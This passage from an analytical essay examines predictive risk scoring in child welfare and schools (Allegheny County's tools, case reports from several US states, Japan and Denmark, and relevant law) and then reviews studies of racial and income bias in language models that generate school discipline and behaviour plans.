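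One reason for keeping the score secret is that a mother may be better off if the judge never learns that she scored 20. But the county could let her check the records behind the score without showing the score to the judge, and she might find that they include someone else's jail term. This would catch only some errors, because she would have less reason to report a mistake that lowered her score, and such mistakes were the more common kind during the AFST's long data fault.

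### Hello Baby, where mothers can opt out

Allegheny County also scores newborns. *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) describes Hello Baby, a programme the county launched as a pilot in September 2020. At the hospital, mothers learn that the county will use its records to decide which extra support to offer them, and they receive a postcard they can send back to opt out. The model runs six weeks after the birth and sorts families into three levels of support. The 5 percent with the highest risk get priority for the most intensive services.

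| | AFST | Hello Baby |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a score exists | Public information, apparently no individual notice | Mothers learn about the use of their records at the hospital |
| Permission to use records | Not required | Assumed unless the mother objects |
| Power to refuse scoring | No | Yes, by postcard |
| Power to see and contest the score | No | Unclear |

The model predicts whether an agency will remove a child because of maltreatment before the child's third birthday. In test data from before the programme began, 19.9 percent of the children the model ranked in the top 5 percent were removed, and they accounted for 54 percent of all removals. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures, but only this order fits the overall removal rate of 1.8 percent.) So about one in five of the mothers with top priority would have had a child removed, the same figure that sounded like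 a threat in the workshops.

Vaithianathan and colleagues think a false positive is unlikely to harm a family, because it leads only to an offer of more help than the family needs. That seems right if a mother can turn down the help without consequences. It is less clearly right if a home visitor must report suspected neglect, and this worried some of the people in Stapleton's workshops.

The opt-out is also weaker than it sounds. A mother receives the postcard just after giving birth, and doing nothing counts as agreement. The model can use fathers' and siblings' records too, but the researchers mention notifying only mothers.

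### The case for scoring without permission

Before launching the AFST, Allegheny County asked two academics, Tim Dare in Auckland and Eileen Gambrill at Berkeley, for an ethical review, which it published in 2017. The county called them independent, although its own account of the project lists both as members of the consortium that won the contract for the tool.

Dare and Gambrill accept that meaningful consent may be impossible to obtain for such a model. Agencies combine data from many sources and use it for purposes other than the one it was collected for. Some people also had no real choice about handing over their data, because they couldn't get essential services otherwise.

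They then argue that the county may score families anyway. A call to the hotline gives the county some reason to look into that particular family, and scoring only after a call exposes fewer people's records than scoring every newborn would. They add that if the county is already entitled to look at the records, the model is just a more effective way for it to do so. They think the strength of this last argument depends on whether a diligent caseworker could, in principle, have found the same information.

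On this reasoning, scoring at birth is different because there has been no call about the family that would justify setting aside the usual expectation of consent. Hello Baby respects that distinction by letting families opt out.

The comparison with a diligent caseworker fits the model's inputs better than its output. A caseworker could discover that a father went to jail in 2009, but couldn't work out by reading the file how much that fact, combined with more than a hundred others, changes the chance of placement. The score is new information about the family, and the county's right to read the file doesn't obviously include a right to create the score.

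A call also justifies some inquiries better than others. If a teacher reports a hungry child, the county has good reason to find out about the people who feed her, but less reason to use the records of a relative who barely knows her. Dare and Gambrill recommended rules for using information about people who are not the main concern of a call. The county replied that neither consent nor privacy was relevant, because it already owned the data and its staff could see them.

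Owning data doesn't settle what an agency may do with them. For example, Maryland made driver's licences available regardless of immigration status, and federal immigration authorities later used the licence data to find people to deport (Glaberson, 2026, *Data and Automation in the Family Policing System*). The AFST score could be used in new ways too. In 2019 Allegheny County said it would explore giving the score to the manager who oversees investigations. Its 2024 summary says that investigators still never see the score, but that is the county's own policy, which it could change.

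Dare and Gambrill also argue that racial bias in the data matters less than it would in policing, because a high score leads to a closer look and then to help. Glaberson, who directs research at Georgetown University's Center on Privacy & Technology, sums this up as "we're here to help" and rejects it. NCCPR, an advocacy group that opposes needless removals, says an investigation is "not a benign act" and can traumatise children even when they are not removed. Both objections are serious, since most investigations end without a finding of maltreatment. But the Larimer trial gives some reason to think that better-chosen investigations prevent injuries, so they can help some children even if they harm others.

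Even if Dare and Gambrill are right about permission, their argument doesn't cover the other kinds of consent. An agency may be unable to get everyone's agreement before combining their records, but it could still write to a family after a decision or correct a false entry. Glaberson asks for independent scrutiny before an agency adopts a tool and "robust opportunities" to challenge decisions afterwards, neither of which depends on each parent's permission.

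### Whose refusal would count

Suppose the mother of the hungry seven-year-old could refuse to let the county score her household. Her boyfriend, who lives with them and has a conviction for hurting a child, would gain most from a refusal and could pressure her into it. The girl may want him gone but be terrified of losing her mother. The mother may want help with food but fear what else an investigator will find. She can't speak for all three of them, so her refusal can't settle whether the county should look at the records.

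A mother's refusal can reasonably be final when the county offers support without any allegation against her, as in Hello Baby. The baby may lose something if she refuses, but the county has no specific reason to think the baby is in danger.

Notifying a family can also put a child at risk. A letter to a screened-out family would let the mother challenge a false report, but the boyfriend might read it and punish the girl for talking to her teacher. An agency could delay the letter, or withhold it when staff record a specific danger. Correcting the file is easier to defend, because a child gains nothing from a record that is wrong about who lives with her.

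Families could also have a say before an agency buys a model. Many participants in a study by Stapleton and colleagues wanted this, and the researchers suggest local laws requiring elected representatives to approve such technology. Such a vote would give the public some control, but the parents most likely to receive high scores may be too few to win it.

### What the law gives families

American law protects parents mainly after the hotline stage. The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from taking away a person's liberty without due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards and the government's interest. If the agency removes a child, the parent is entitled to a hearing. Courts have generally not treated the start of an investigation as a loss of liberty, so parents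 have no similar right to a hearing before the decision that the AFST informs.

Federal law makes some child protection grants conditional on investigators telling people at first contact about the allegations against them, but this rule doesn't cover risk scores.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, although the formula was secret. It did so partly because the defendant could see the report containing his score and check much of the information behind it. Parents scored by the AFST can't see their score, but the county doesn't show it to judges either.

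Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a separate right to be heard. A child who can form views may express them in all matters affecting the child, and adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity, though the child has no veto. The child must also have an opportunity to be heard in judicial and administrative proceedings, directly or through a representative. Article 12 would be hard to apply at a hotline, where staff often decide before anyone from the agency has spoken to the child. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, so it doesn't bind Allegheny County.

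In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a public authority process personal data without consent when it needs the data for a task set by law. People still have the right to be told about the processing, to get a copy of their data and to object, but governments can restrict these rights, for instance to protect a child.

Article 22 of the GDPR adds a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that provide safeguards. The article seems not to cover a hotline where a caseworker makes the decision. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A European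 version of Allegheny's default might meet that test, but this is uncertain because the county's staff often override the default.

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as "high-risk", including those that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The Act doesn't name child protection scores. A tool like Hello Baby, which helps to allocate services, would fit the benefits and services category more easily than one like the AFST. Authorities must tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. People also have a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, but no general right to refuse. These rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

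## Case reports of systems dropped, challenged or kept

Families have rarely ended a scoring system by using their legal rights. In most well-documented cases, the pressure came from journalists or officials who had stopped believing the scores. Pasco County, Florida, is an exception, because people the sheriff had listed as likely offenders sued and won a settlement.

A good case report can prove that a certain failure happens, and often how, but not how common it is. Newspapers write about a model that produces absurd scores, or about a child who dies after an agency screened out a report, but they have little reason to write about a model that works tolerably for ten years. Nobody has a full list of the agencies using these models either, so five known failures could be five out of ten or five out of two hundred.

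### Scores that staff could not believe

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services bought Rapid Safety Feedback, which most of the counties in Eiermann's study also used. In Illinois, the software estimated the chance that a child would die or be seriously injured within two years. David Jackson and Gary Marx of the *Chicago Tribune* reported in December 2017 that the software had given more than 4,100 children a probability of 90 percent or higher, and 369 children under nine a probability of 100 percent. The alerts overwhelmed caseworkers. Officials told the newspaper that other children had died with little warning from the software.

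If the percentages had been accurate, about 3,700 of those 4,100 children would have died or been seriously injured within two years. The whole United States recorded 1,979 deaths from maltreatment in 2023. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, but the figure is still not credible for one state.

The department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". Eckerd, the non-profit organisation that supplied it, conceded that it could have worded the alerts better. The percentages may have expressed how closely a case resembled past tragedies rather than the probability of another one. The *Tribune*'s figures don't rule out that such a model put cases in a useful order, but a caseworker with hundreds of children at "100 percent" couldn't tell whom to visit first.

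Japan's Children and Families Agency found a problem with its tool before putting it into use. The tool was meant to help child guidance centres decide whether to take a child into temporary custody. A caseworker would answer 91 questions, and the system would score the child's need for custody from 0 to 100. The developers trained it on about 5,000 past cases, and the project cost about one billion yen.

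When the agency tried the tool on 100 old cases, staff judged 62 of the scores doubtful, the *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported in March 2025. In one case, a girl had described a severe beating by her mother, and the system scored the need for custody at 2 or 3 out of 100. The agency explained that abuse takes too many forms for 5,000 records to cover, and it shelved the tool.

This test measured how far the tool agreed with staff, who may have been wrong about some of the 62, though very unlikely about the girl. Testing the tool on a hundred old cases was enough to stop the project before any child's custody depended on a score.

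### Objections from the public

Oregon dropped its Safety at Screening Tool, which hotline staff had used since 2018 to predict whether a reported child would later enter foster care or face another investigation. The designers modelled it on Allegheny County's tool, but they used only child welfare records and added a "fairness correction" intended to reduce racial bias.

In April 2022 the Associated Press reported on research by Cheng and colleagues, who had found that the tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, would have produced a wider racial gap on its own than the county's caseworkers did. Oregon officials called the findings concerning. A few weeks later, Oregon's agency told its staff that they would stop using the state's tool at the end of June, to reduce disparities in which families it investigated. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the tool would no longer be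 necessary because the state was moving to a checklist system called Structured Decision Making, and declined to give further reasons.

Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), a blog post that favours predictive models, accuses the Associated Press of misrepresenting the research and of being eager to take credit for Oregon's decision. The first complaint is partly fair if readers concluded that the tool had widened the gap in practice, since the wide gap came from a simulation. The timing suggests that the coverage influenced Oregon's decision, but the agency never said so. The decision is weak evidence that Oregon's own tool was unfair, because the agency gave no figures for the disparities it hoped to reduce.

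In Denmark, public anger stopped a model before it had gone into general use. The municipality of Gladsaxe, near Copenhagen, wanted to find vulnerable children before they showed any sign of needing help. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, described the proposed points system in its 2019 report *Automating Society*:

| Fact about the family | Points |
|---|---|
| A parent's mental illness | 3,000 |
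| A missed doctor's appointment | 1,000 |
| Unemployment | 500 |
| A missed dentist's appointment | 300 |

Divorce counted too. A mother with depression who had lost her job and missed a dentist appointment would have had 3,800 points before anyone had expressed any concern about her child.

The plan became public in 2018, when the newspaper *Politiken* reported it. Gladsaxe and two other municipalities had asked for an exemption from data protection rules so that they could combine the records, and the government wanted to make such systems possible across the country. The government put its proposal on hold after the uproar. Late that year, thieves stole a computer from Gladsaxe's town hall that held personal data on about 20,000 residents. The theft weakened the municipality's case for being trusted with more data, though it had nothing to do with how well the model predicted.

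Gladsaxe's model would have scored every family with children, so it lacked the justification that Dare and Gambrill relied on for the AFST, that someone had already called about the family being scored. Nobody knows whether the model would have found children in need, because the project ended before anyone could track what happened to the families it scored.

### Two tools that survived criticism

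New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used an algorithm since 2018 to score families and pick out cases for extra review by staff. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) reports that the original model has grown into six algorithms.

The news organisation The Markup revealed the details of the first one in a May 2025 investigation, which Defector summarises. The model uses 279 variables, and its developers built it from cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. Severe harm is closer than placement to what an agency wants to prevent. Most of the criticism is about the inputs, which include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood and whether anyone abused the parent in childhood. Earlier involvement with ACS also counts, even if it led to no finding of abuse or neglect, so one needless investigation can make the next review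 more likely.

Another input is whether a parent is "unable/unwilling" to meet a child's basic needs for food, clothing, shelter or medical care, so a single entry covers both poverty and neglect.

ACS's own technical audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups". The agency attributes this partly to real differences between the groups and partly to implicit and systemic bias. It has kept the model and argues that public oversight is unnecessary because the algorithms only set priorities for staff and make no final decisions. City law requires yearly disclosures about such systems, but according to Defector, these disclosures don't describe in detail the training data or how caseworkers use the results.

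Defector is openly hostile to ACS, which it calls a policing agency, but ACS's argument is still weaker than it sounds. In the Northampton County trial, supervisors also made every decision themselves, yet access to the scores led to more placements of high-scoring children. An extra review might protect a child whom an overworked investigator had missed, or it might turn up faults that a reviewer would have found in any home. ACS could find out by comparing hospital injuries in cases just above the cut-off for review with those in cases just below it.

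Allegheny County has also kept its tool, although critics allege that its use of mental health and addiction treatment records penalises parents for having a disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids public bodies to do that. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported, citing unnamed sources, that the US Justice Department's civil rights lawyers were examining the tool after receiving complaints.

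Two months later the agency's reporters described a couple with disabilities whose baby daughter the county had taken into foster care. The parents suspected that the AFST had flagged them because of their disabilities, but they couldn't check because families don't see their scores. The county might have investigated them anyway because of what the caller said. Deciding between these explanations would require both the score and the hotline record.

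Child Welfare Monitor replies that something parents can't control may still raise the risk to their child. Such factors can help predict risk, and a hotline that ignored a parent's severe untreated illness would put children in danger. But the argument is a weaker defence of using these particular records, since the ACLU found that the model predicts almost as well without them.

The county generally argues that the alternative is worse. Erin Dalton, who directs its Department of Human Services, said that no worker should have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information", according to the National Criminal Justice Association's summary of an Associated Press report. In Statecraft's *How to Fix Risk Assessment in Child Welfare*, Alex Jutca, the department's head of analytics, says that staff can override the system. For example, a teenager may get a high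 score because he is heading for juvenile probation but still be safe at home. Jutca also acknowledges that judges' removal decisions may be biased, and cites the link between the scores and hospital injuries as reassurance.

These are fair arguments for having a tool, but they don't show that it needs treatment records. The Justice Department does not appear to have announced a finding, so the legal question is still open.

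### Lists of children in Florida and Wisconsin

In Pasco County, Florida, people on a sheriff's office list faced consequences much like a punishment. Kathleen McGrory and Neil Bedi of the *Tampa Bay Times* revealed in 2020 that the office kept two lists. The first named people the office considered likely to break the law again. An algorithm scored them on their criminal histories, including charges prosecutors had dropped and crimes the police only suspected them of committing. Analysts then made the final selection.

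Deputies went to these people's homes repeatedly, often with no evidence of a new crime, and wrote tickets for things such as overgrown grass. The office had targeted nearly 1,000 people in five years, and at least one in ten of them was under 18. Deputies looked for one 15-year-old at least 21 times in about five months. A former deputy said the aim was to make people's lives miserable until they moved away or sued.

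The second list named 420 schoolchildren who, in the office's view, might "fall into a life of crime". The office compiled it from poor grades, absences, school discipline records and child welfare histories. Those histories could include abuse or witnessing violence at home, so being a victim could make a child more likely to be listed. The office did not tell the children or their parents.

The sheriff's office defended its methods as a way of reducing crime and said it used the school list only to offer pupils mentoring and support. After the reports, the school district restricted the office's access to student data. Four residents sued over the first list with help from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. In December 2024 the sheriff's office settled for $105,000, admitted it had violated the residents' constitutional rights and agreed not to bring the programme back.

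The lawsuit concerned the visits, fines and arrests. It did not settle whether a school may share a child's grades with the police, or whether the school list predicted anything. The *Times* also did not show that deputies treated the 420 pupils the way they treated people on the first list. When the same office both offers help and makes threats, a child who finds a deputy at the door can't easily tell which the deputy has come to do.

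Wisconsin's education department developed the Dropout Early Warning System for a gentler purpose. It uses data such as attendance, discipline and test scores to estimate how likely a pupil in the middle grades is to graduate from high school on time. Schools receive a rating of low, moderate or high risk for each pupil and decide how to respond.

Todd Feathers reported in The Markup in 2023 that Wisconsin's system for predicting whether pupils would graduate on time was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not. The state's unpublished analysis had found that false alarms were much more common for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white ones. Neither finding proves that the model ranked pupils badly, because false alarms are common whenever the predicted outcome is rare. Wisconsin was still using the system when the article appeared.

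That same year Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe published *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, which examined nearly ten years of the state's data. They confirmed that the system sorted pupils accurately by risk. To test whether the labels helped, they compared pupils just above and just below the cutoff between two risk levels, who were almost identical except for the label the school saw. The higher-risk label may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the data were also compatible with no effect.

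A school that learns a pupil is at high risk still needs a tutor, a counsellor or a bus to bring him in. Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that the state needs individual scores to decide where such help should go, because so much of the risk depends on the school. If 40 of the 100 pupils at one school will drop out, and 5 of the 100 at another, offering help to everyone at the first school reaches 40 of the 45 future dropouts without labelling any child. A perfect model could reach all 45 with the same 100 places, but real models are far from perfect.

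This argument works less well at a child protection hotline. Nobody would mind if an agency funded tutoring or food for a whole school, but it can't reasonably investigate every parent in a neighbourhood just because the neighbourhood's average risk is high.

### Kentucky, where staff use a checklist

Systems without a predictive model also fail. In Kentucky, hotline staff screen reports with an intake checklist from Structured Decision Making, which Oregon chose to replace its algorithm. The Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *C2.3 Acceptance Criteria* describes the state's tools as helping staff make consistent, accurate and equitable decisions.

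The Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *C2.5 Completing the CPS Intake* sets out the steps for screening a report of maltreatment. The worker first checks whether the report falls outside the agency's remit or calls for something other than an investigation. If neither applies, the worker goes through the criteria for each type of maltreatment. The agency accepts the report for investigation only if the worker ticks at least one criterion. A supervisor must approve every report that fails the criteria before the worker's shift ends. The supervisor must also check the ticks against the allegations and the family's history. A second set of questions determines whether an investigator must respond within 4, 24 or 48 hours. Staff can depart from the recommended response time if the case has unusual features. In March 2026 the manual largely replaced the word "override" with "consultative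 decision".

*Kentucky officials missed chances to help a Louisville girl* (Ladd, 2026) describes an eight-year-old who nearly died of neglect. She weighed 22 pounds (about 10 kilograms) when first responders found her in November 2023. A year earlier, state staff had screened out a report that she had suffered infections and that nobody was bathing her properly. The teacher's call about the hungry, unwashed seven-year-old would sound similar to that report.

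The manual has changed since 2022, so the girl's case is weak evidence about the current checklist. A predictive model might have flagged the danger if her family had a long record, but probably not if they had none. When Allegheny's developers scored 18 children who later died or nearly died, half scored well below the high-risk threshold.

A Kentucky Lantern investigation brought her case to public attention. Its first instalment, *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they’re at risk* (Ladd, 2026), says that the state screens out about half of all reports, and that dozens of children with earlier screened-out reports die or nearly die every year. The Kentucky Child Fatality and Near Fatality External Review Panel's *2025 Annual Report* covers 72 deaths and 176 near-deaths from the year to June 2024. The panel found problems with the agency's work in 182 of these 248 cases.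 In 63 of them, the agency had at some point screened out a report, according to the local news site LINK nky.

The panel starts with children who died or nearly died and looks back, so the 63 cases are not necessarily 63 mistakes. If an agency screens out half of its reports and the decisions are independent, the chance that a family reported three times has had at least one report screened out is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. Many families with long histories will therefore have a screened-out report on file even if every decision was sensible at the time. In the panel's cases, 156 families had some history with the agency, so at least 93 of them had no recorded screen-out.

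An investigation doesn't guarantee safety either. Focal News' *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026) describes a five-month-old who died while sharing a bed with adults. The agency had screened out a report about one of the adults months before, but a caseworker had also visited the home a month before the death and judged the baby's sleeping arrangement "appropriate".

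Kentucky doesn't seem to screen out an unusually large share of reports. CWLA's *Kentucky 2026* (2026) says the state screened in 44,353 of 91,234 referrals in 2024. That is 48.6 percent, slightly above the national figure of 47.1 percent. But in 2016 the review panel warned that screening out might also "serve to control workload", and caseloads are still heavy. Focal News puts the average in June 2026 at 30 cases per worker, above the state's legal limit of 25. If staff screen out more reports when investigators are busy, a child's chance of a visit depends partly on how many other children were reported that week.

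KET's *Lawmakers Question New Tools Used By Social Workers* reports that members of the legislature's oversight committee raised concerns about the agency's tools for deciding when to remove a child. In December 2025 the committee asked its staff to study screening. The resulting memorandum, which the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission adopted in October 2026, describes the process and lists common criticisms, including that the screening criteria are narrower than the state's legal definition of maltreatment. If so, a worker can follow the checklist correctly and still turn away a child whom the law was meant to cover.

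According to the memorandum's figures for 2025, published by Focal News, the agency investigated 58,778 reports, rejected 33,827 for not meeting the criteria and marked another 27,695 as needing resources. Nearly half of the uninvestigated reports were therefore recognised as involving a need for help, but the figures don't include how many of those families received any. A spokesperson for the Cabinet told reporters that its computer system now sends urgent alerts when new information about risk appears on an active case, and that higher pay and recruitment have reduced caseloads. The alerts would not have helped the Louisville girl if the agency had no open case on her.

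The committee had asked for an outline of the process and summary statistics, so its staff did not reopen individual reports. To learn how often the checklist fails, they would need to take a random sample of several hundred of the 33,827 rejected reports and find out what happened to the children, including the many whose cases never reach a newspaper or review panel.

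## Experiments with language models that judge children

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can take a teacher's account of a fight and generate a written answer about who was to blame and what the school should do. This is much closer to a judgement about what response a child deserves and why than the output of a risk model, which only turns records into a probability. About a third of American teachers use AI at least weekly, according to a survey cited in Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, and plans for dealing with pupils' behaviour are a fairly common use.

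Researchers often test such models by writing one request, changing only the child's name, and comparing the answers over many runs. If the answers are regularly harsher for Lakeesha than for Annie, the difference must come from something the model associates with the names.

### Ratings and punishments for girls

Adultification bias is the tendency to see Black girls as more grown-up than White girls of the same age, and therefore as more defiant, more sexual and more to blame. It affects judgements about what a child deserves because a child who seems older also seems more responsible. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, looked for this bias in models from OpenAI and Meta.

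The researchers first asked each model direct questions, such as how defiant Black girls are on a scale from 1 to 5, and repeated each question 50 times per racial group. On traits linked to the bias, such as defiance and being a danger to others, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B rated Black girls 4.83 on average and White girls 3.10. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the only model to reverse the pattern, rating Black girls lower than White girls on these traits and higher on being sweet, kind and gentle.

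The ratings are weak evidence about how a model would treat a child. Across all the models, Black girls scored 0.62 points higher on the adultification traits, but they also scored 0.43 points higher on the sweet ones. Much of the gap may therefore come from a general tendency to rate Black girls higher on any trait. The task is also unrealistic, because a teacher has no need to ask a model to rate how defiant a race is.

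The second test was closer to a decision. Castleman and Korolova asked a model to invent profiles of two girls, such as Erin and Latasha, who were both "acting out", and to assign them suspension or detention. In another version, one girl had committed a minor crime and the other stood wrongly accused, and the model chose which was which. The bias score is the share of Black girls who got the harsher result minus the share of White girls who did:

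| Model | Gap in presumed guilt | Gap in suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 points | +16 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +8 points | +14 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3 points | +9 points |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −5 points | +4 points |

A gap of 16 points could mean, for example, that GPT-4o suspended 58 percent of the Black girls and 42 percent of the White girls. The suspension gaps for the two largest models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, were statistically significant at Castleman and Korolova's 1 percent level. None of the gaps in presumed guilt between Black and White girls was significant, although the paper's introduction lists guilt among the biases it found. Llama-3.1-70B did pick White girls as guilty significantly more often than Asian girls.

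GPT-4o gave flattering answers about Black girls when asked openly about race and assigned guilt evenly, but it suspended Black girls more often. Castleman and Korolova suspect that developers have worked harder on bias in criminal settings because it gets regulators' attention. A school that checked the model by asking it about Black girls would not have detected the bias in its suspensions.

The model made up the girls' conduct as well as their punishments, which affects what the suspension gap means. In one published example, Llama-3.1-70B had Erin talk back to teachers, while Latasha got into a physical fight and damaged property. It also made Latasha a year older. Many schools would punish Latasha more severely given those facts, but the stereotype had already entered when the model invented them.

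In terms of the desert formula, the model supplied both the base and the treatment. When a teacher describes a real fight, at least some of the facts are already set, so the same model might treat the two girls alike. But if the report is short, the model might fill the gaps with details like those it invented for Latasha.

### Tests on newer models

OpenAI and Meta have since replaced all four models. Nobody seems to have repeated the paired-profile experiment on models from 2026, but several newer studies address some of the same questions.

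*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a school setting. The researchers told six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, that they were school counsellors with 15 years' experience and asked them multiple-choice questions about pupils. The questions used labels instead of names, so the same description might concern "a student", a low-income student or a Black girl. The models gave 243,000 answers across ten kinds of decision, including discipline.

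Income affected the models' ratings more consistently than race did. When the description contained little besides the label, the models rated low-income pupils' prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower than those of "a student" on a four-point scale, and affluent pupils' prospects 0.39 points higher. The models rated Black girls higher than the unlabelled student as candidates for college, the opposite of the bias that earlier research has found in teachers.

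GPT-5.2 was the least biased of the six models. It rated only one of 14 groups, working-class pupils, significantly differently from the unlabelled student. That comparison leaves out discipline because the answers to the discipline questions weren't consistent enough to combine. The paper's text doesn't compare how severely the models punished pupils of different races, so it doesn't show whether the gap that Castleman and Korolova found has gone.

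One question asked the models whether a pupil's problems came from a lack of effort or from outside circumstances. When a pupil's description was favourable but vague, the models attributed the problems more to lack of effort for working-class and immigrant pupils than for the unlabelled student. When the researchers supplied average marks and attendance figures instead, the pattern reversed for both groups. Across all the groups in the decisions that could be combined, the average difference was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures. One model, DeepSeek Reasoner, stayed biased even with the figures.

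The label seems to count most when the model has little else to go on, which is a problem when a teacher in a hurry writes a two-line incident report. But a list of marks and absences differs from an account of who hit whom, and the study didn't test whether a fuller account of an incident would also reduce the label's influence.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) varied the names in short biographical sketches and had 19 models, including GPT-5, answer yes-or-no questions about the people described. Eighteen of the models called people with Black names aggressive more often than people with White names, but by an average of only 1.2 percentage points. The gap was larger for self-discipline, which the models attributed to people with Black names 6 points less often.

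The way people wrote affected the models' judgements much more than their names did. Törnberg prepared texts with the same content in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The models judged the dialect version angry 15 points more often and self-disciplined 15 points less often. The texts weren't about children, but schools often ask pupils to write down their side of a fight. Even if a school removed every name from those statements, the dialect could still give the model a strong clue to who wrote them.

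Names also suggest more than race, which complicates any paired-name result. For *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) collected 300,000 responses from six models small enough to run locally. Gender had the largest effect on which names the models preferred, followed by the age the name suggested, its popularity and then race. If a researcher compares a common White name with a rare Black one, part of the difference may come from rarity. Using many names for each group helps only if the groups also match on popularity and age.

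Parents' names can also affect a model's judgement. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) reports preliminary results from four models that divided parenting time in invented Czech custody disputes. The parent with a problem, such as a history of partner violence, was called Adam, Eve, "PARENT1" or "PARENT2". GPT-5 nano treated Adam and Eve fairly similarly, but the other models gave Eve substantially more time than Adam in otherwise identical cases. The differences were most prominent for some of the gravest problems, including child abuse.

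### Behaviour plans from school software

Teachers often use language models through assistants designed for schools. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit organisation that assesses technology for children, rated four of these assistants a "moderate risk" overall. It found racial bias in behaviour plans generated by two of them, Google's Gemini tool for classrooms and MagicSchool.

Its staff described a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same request 50 times with names that Americans tend to associate with White people and 50 times with names they tend to associate with Black people, splitting each set evenly between boys' and girls' names. Unlike Castleman and Korolova, they kept the conduct the same. Chalkbeat reports that Gemini's plan for Annie recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression, while Lakeesha's recommended "immediate"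 responses. Kareem's plan included defining expectations clearly and teaching replacement behaviours, but didn't mention positive reinforcement.

A good teacher might give any of this advice. In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, says the plans for Black-coded names looked "pretty good" one at a time. He noticed differences only when he compared the whole sets.

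Suppose, for illustration, that a tool recommends calming the pupil down in 70 percent of its plans for White names and 50 percent of its plans for Black names. A teacher who receives a plan for Lakeesha without that advice has no reason to be suspicious, because 30 percent of the plans for White names lack it too. In 50 plans for each group, the advice would appear about 35 times for White names and 25 times for Black names. Even then, a tool that treated the names alike would produce a gap at least that large by chance about 4 times in 100.

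A teacher might request three or four such plans a year, for children who really do behave differently. She never sees what the tool would have written about Lakeesha if her name had been Annie. Reading each plan carefully won't help much, because there may be nothing wrong with any single plan. Only someone who can run the same request many times, such as the company, a school district or an outside tester, can find the pattern.

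Google and MagicSchool both replied that they could not reproduce the result. The finding may have been partly chance, the companies may have judged the plans differently, or the software may have changed in the meantime. Chalkbeat quotes examples of the plans without giving rates, so readers can't tell how large the reported difference was. Google nevertheless switched off the shortcut that offered teachers behaviour strategies while it did more testing. MagicSchool said it tells teachers not to enter pupils' names, which is sensible advice but leaves other clues, such as dialect, in place.

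An appendix to Hardy's *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports rates from a smaller experiment on a third product, Khan Academy's Khanmigo. In July 2024, Hardy used it to generate special-education plans for a pupil who was always described as struggling in a third-grade maths class and good at sports. The request stated the pupil's race outright, and Hardy added spaces to it so that the tool would produce a different plan each time. After removing duplicates and a few off-topic plans, Hardy had 69 to compare.

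| Share of plans that included | Black pupils (25 plans) | Hispanic pupils (23) | White pupils (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Short-term behaviour goals | 68% | 61% | 24% |
| Consistent routines to reduce misbehaviour | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Timers to keep the pupil on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |

Although the request didn't mention misbehaviour, the tool more often treated the same difficulty with maths as a need for teaching when the pupil was White and as a need for control when the pupil was Black. In the United States these plans are legally binding once a school adopts them, so the difference could determine how much of a teacher's time a child gets.

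The differences are too large to be due to chance, but the set-up was artificial. Hardy typed the pupil's race into the box meant for a disability, which few teachers would do, and deliberately gave the tool poor information. The version tested is also more than two years old. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools not to use AI for special-education or behaviour plans, partly because such plans should draw on information from many sources over a long period, and the tools are given very little of it.

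### From blame to consequences

Deciding what should happen to a child involves more than deciding whether the child is responsible for something. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) separated these two steps in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, though their experiment was about patients who needed a kidney transplant. They gave 12 language models cases that earlier researchers had put to people. Seven of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 versions in total.

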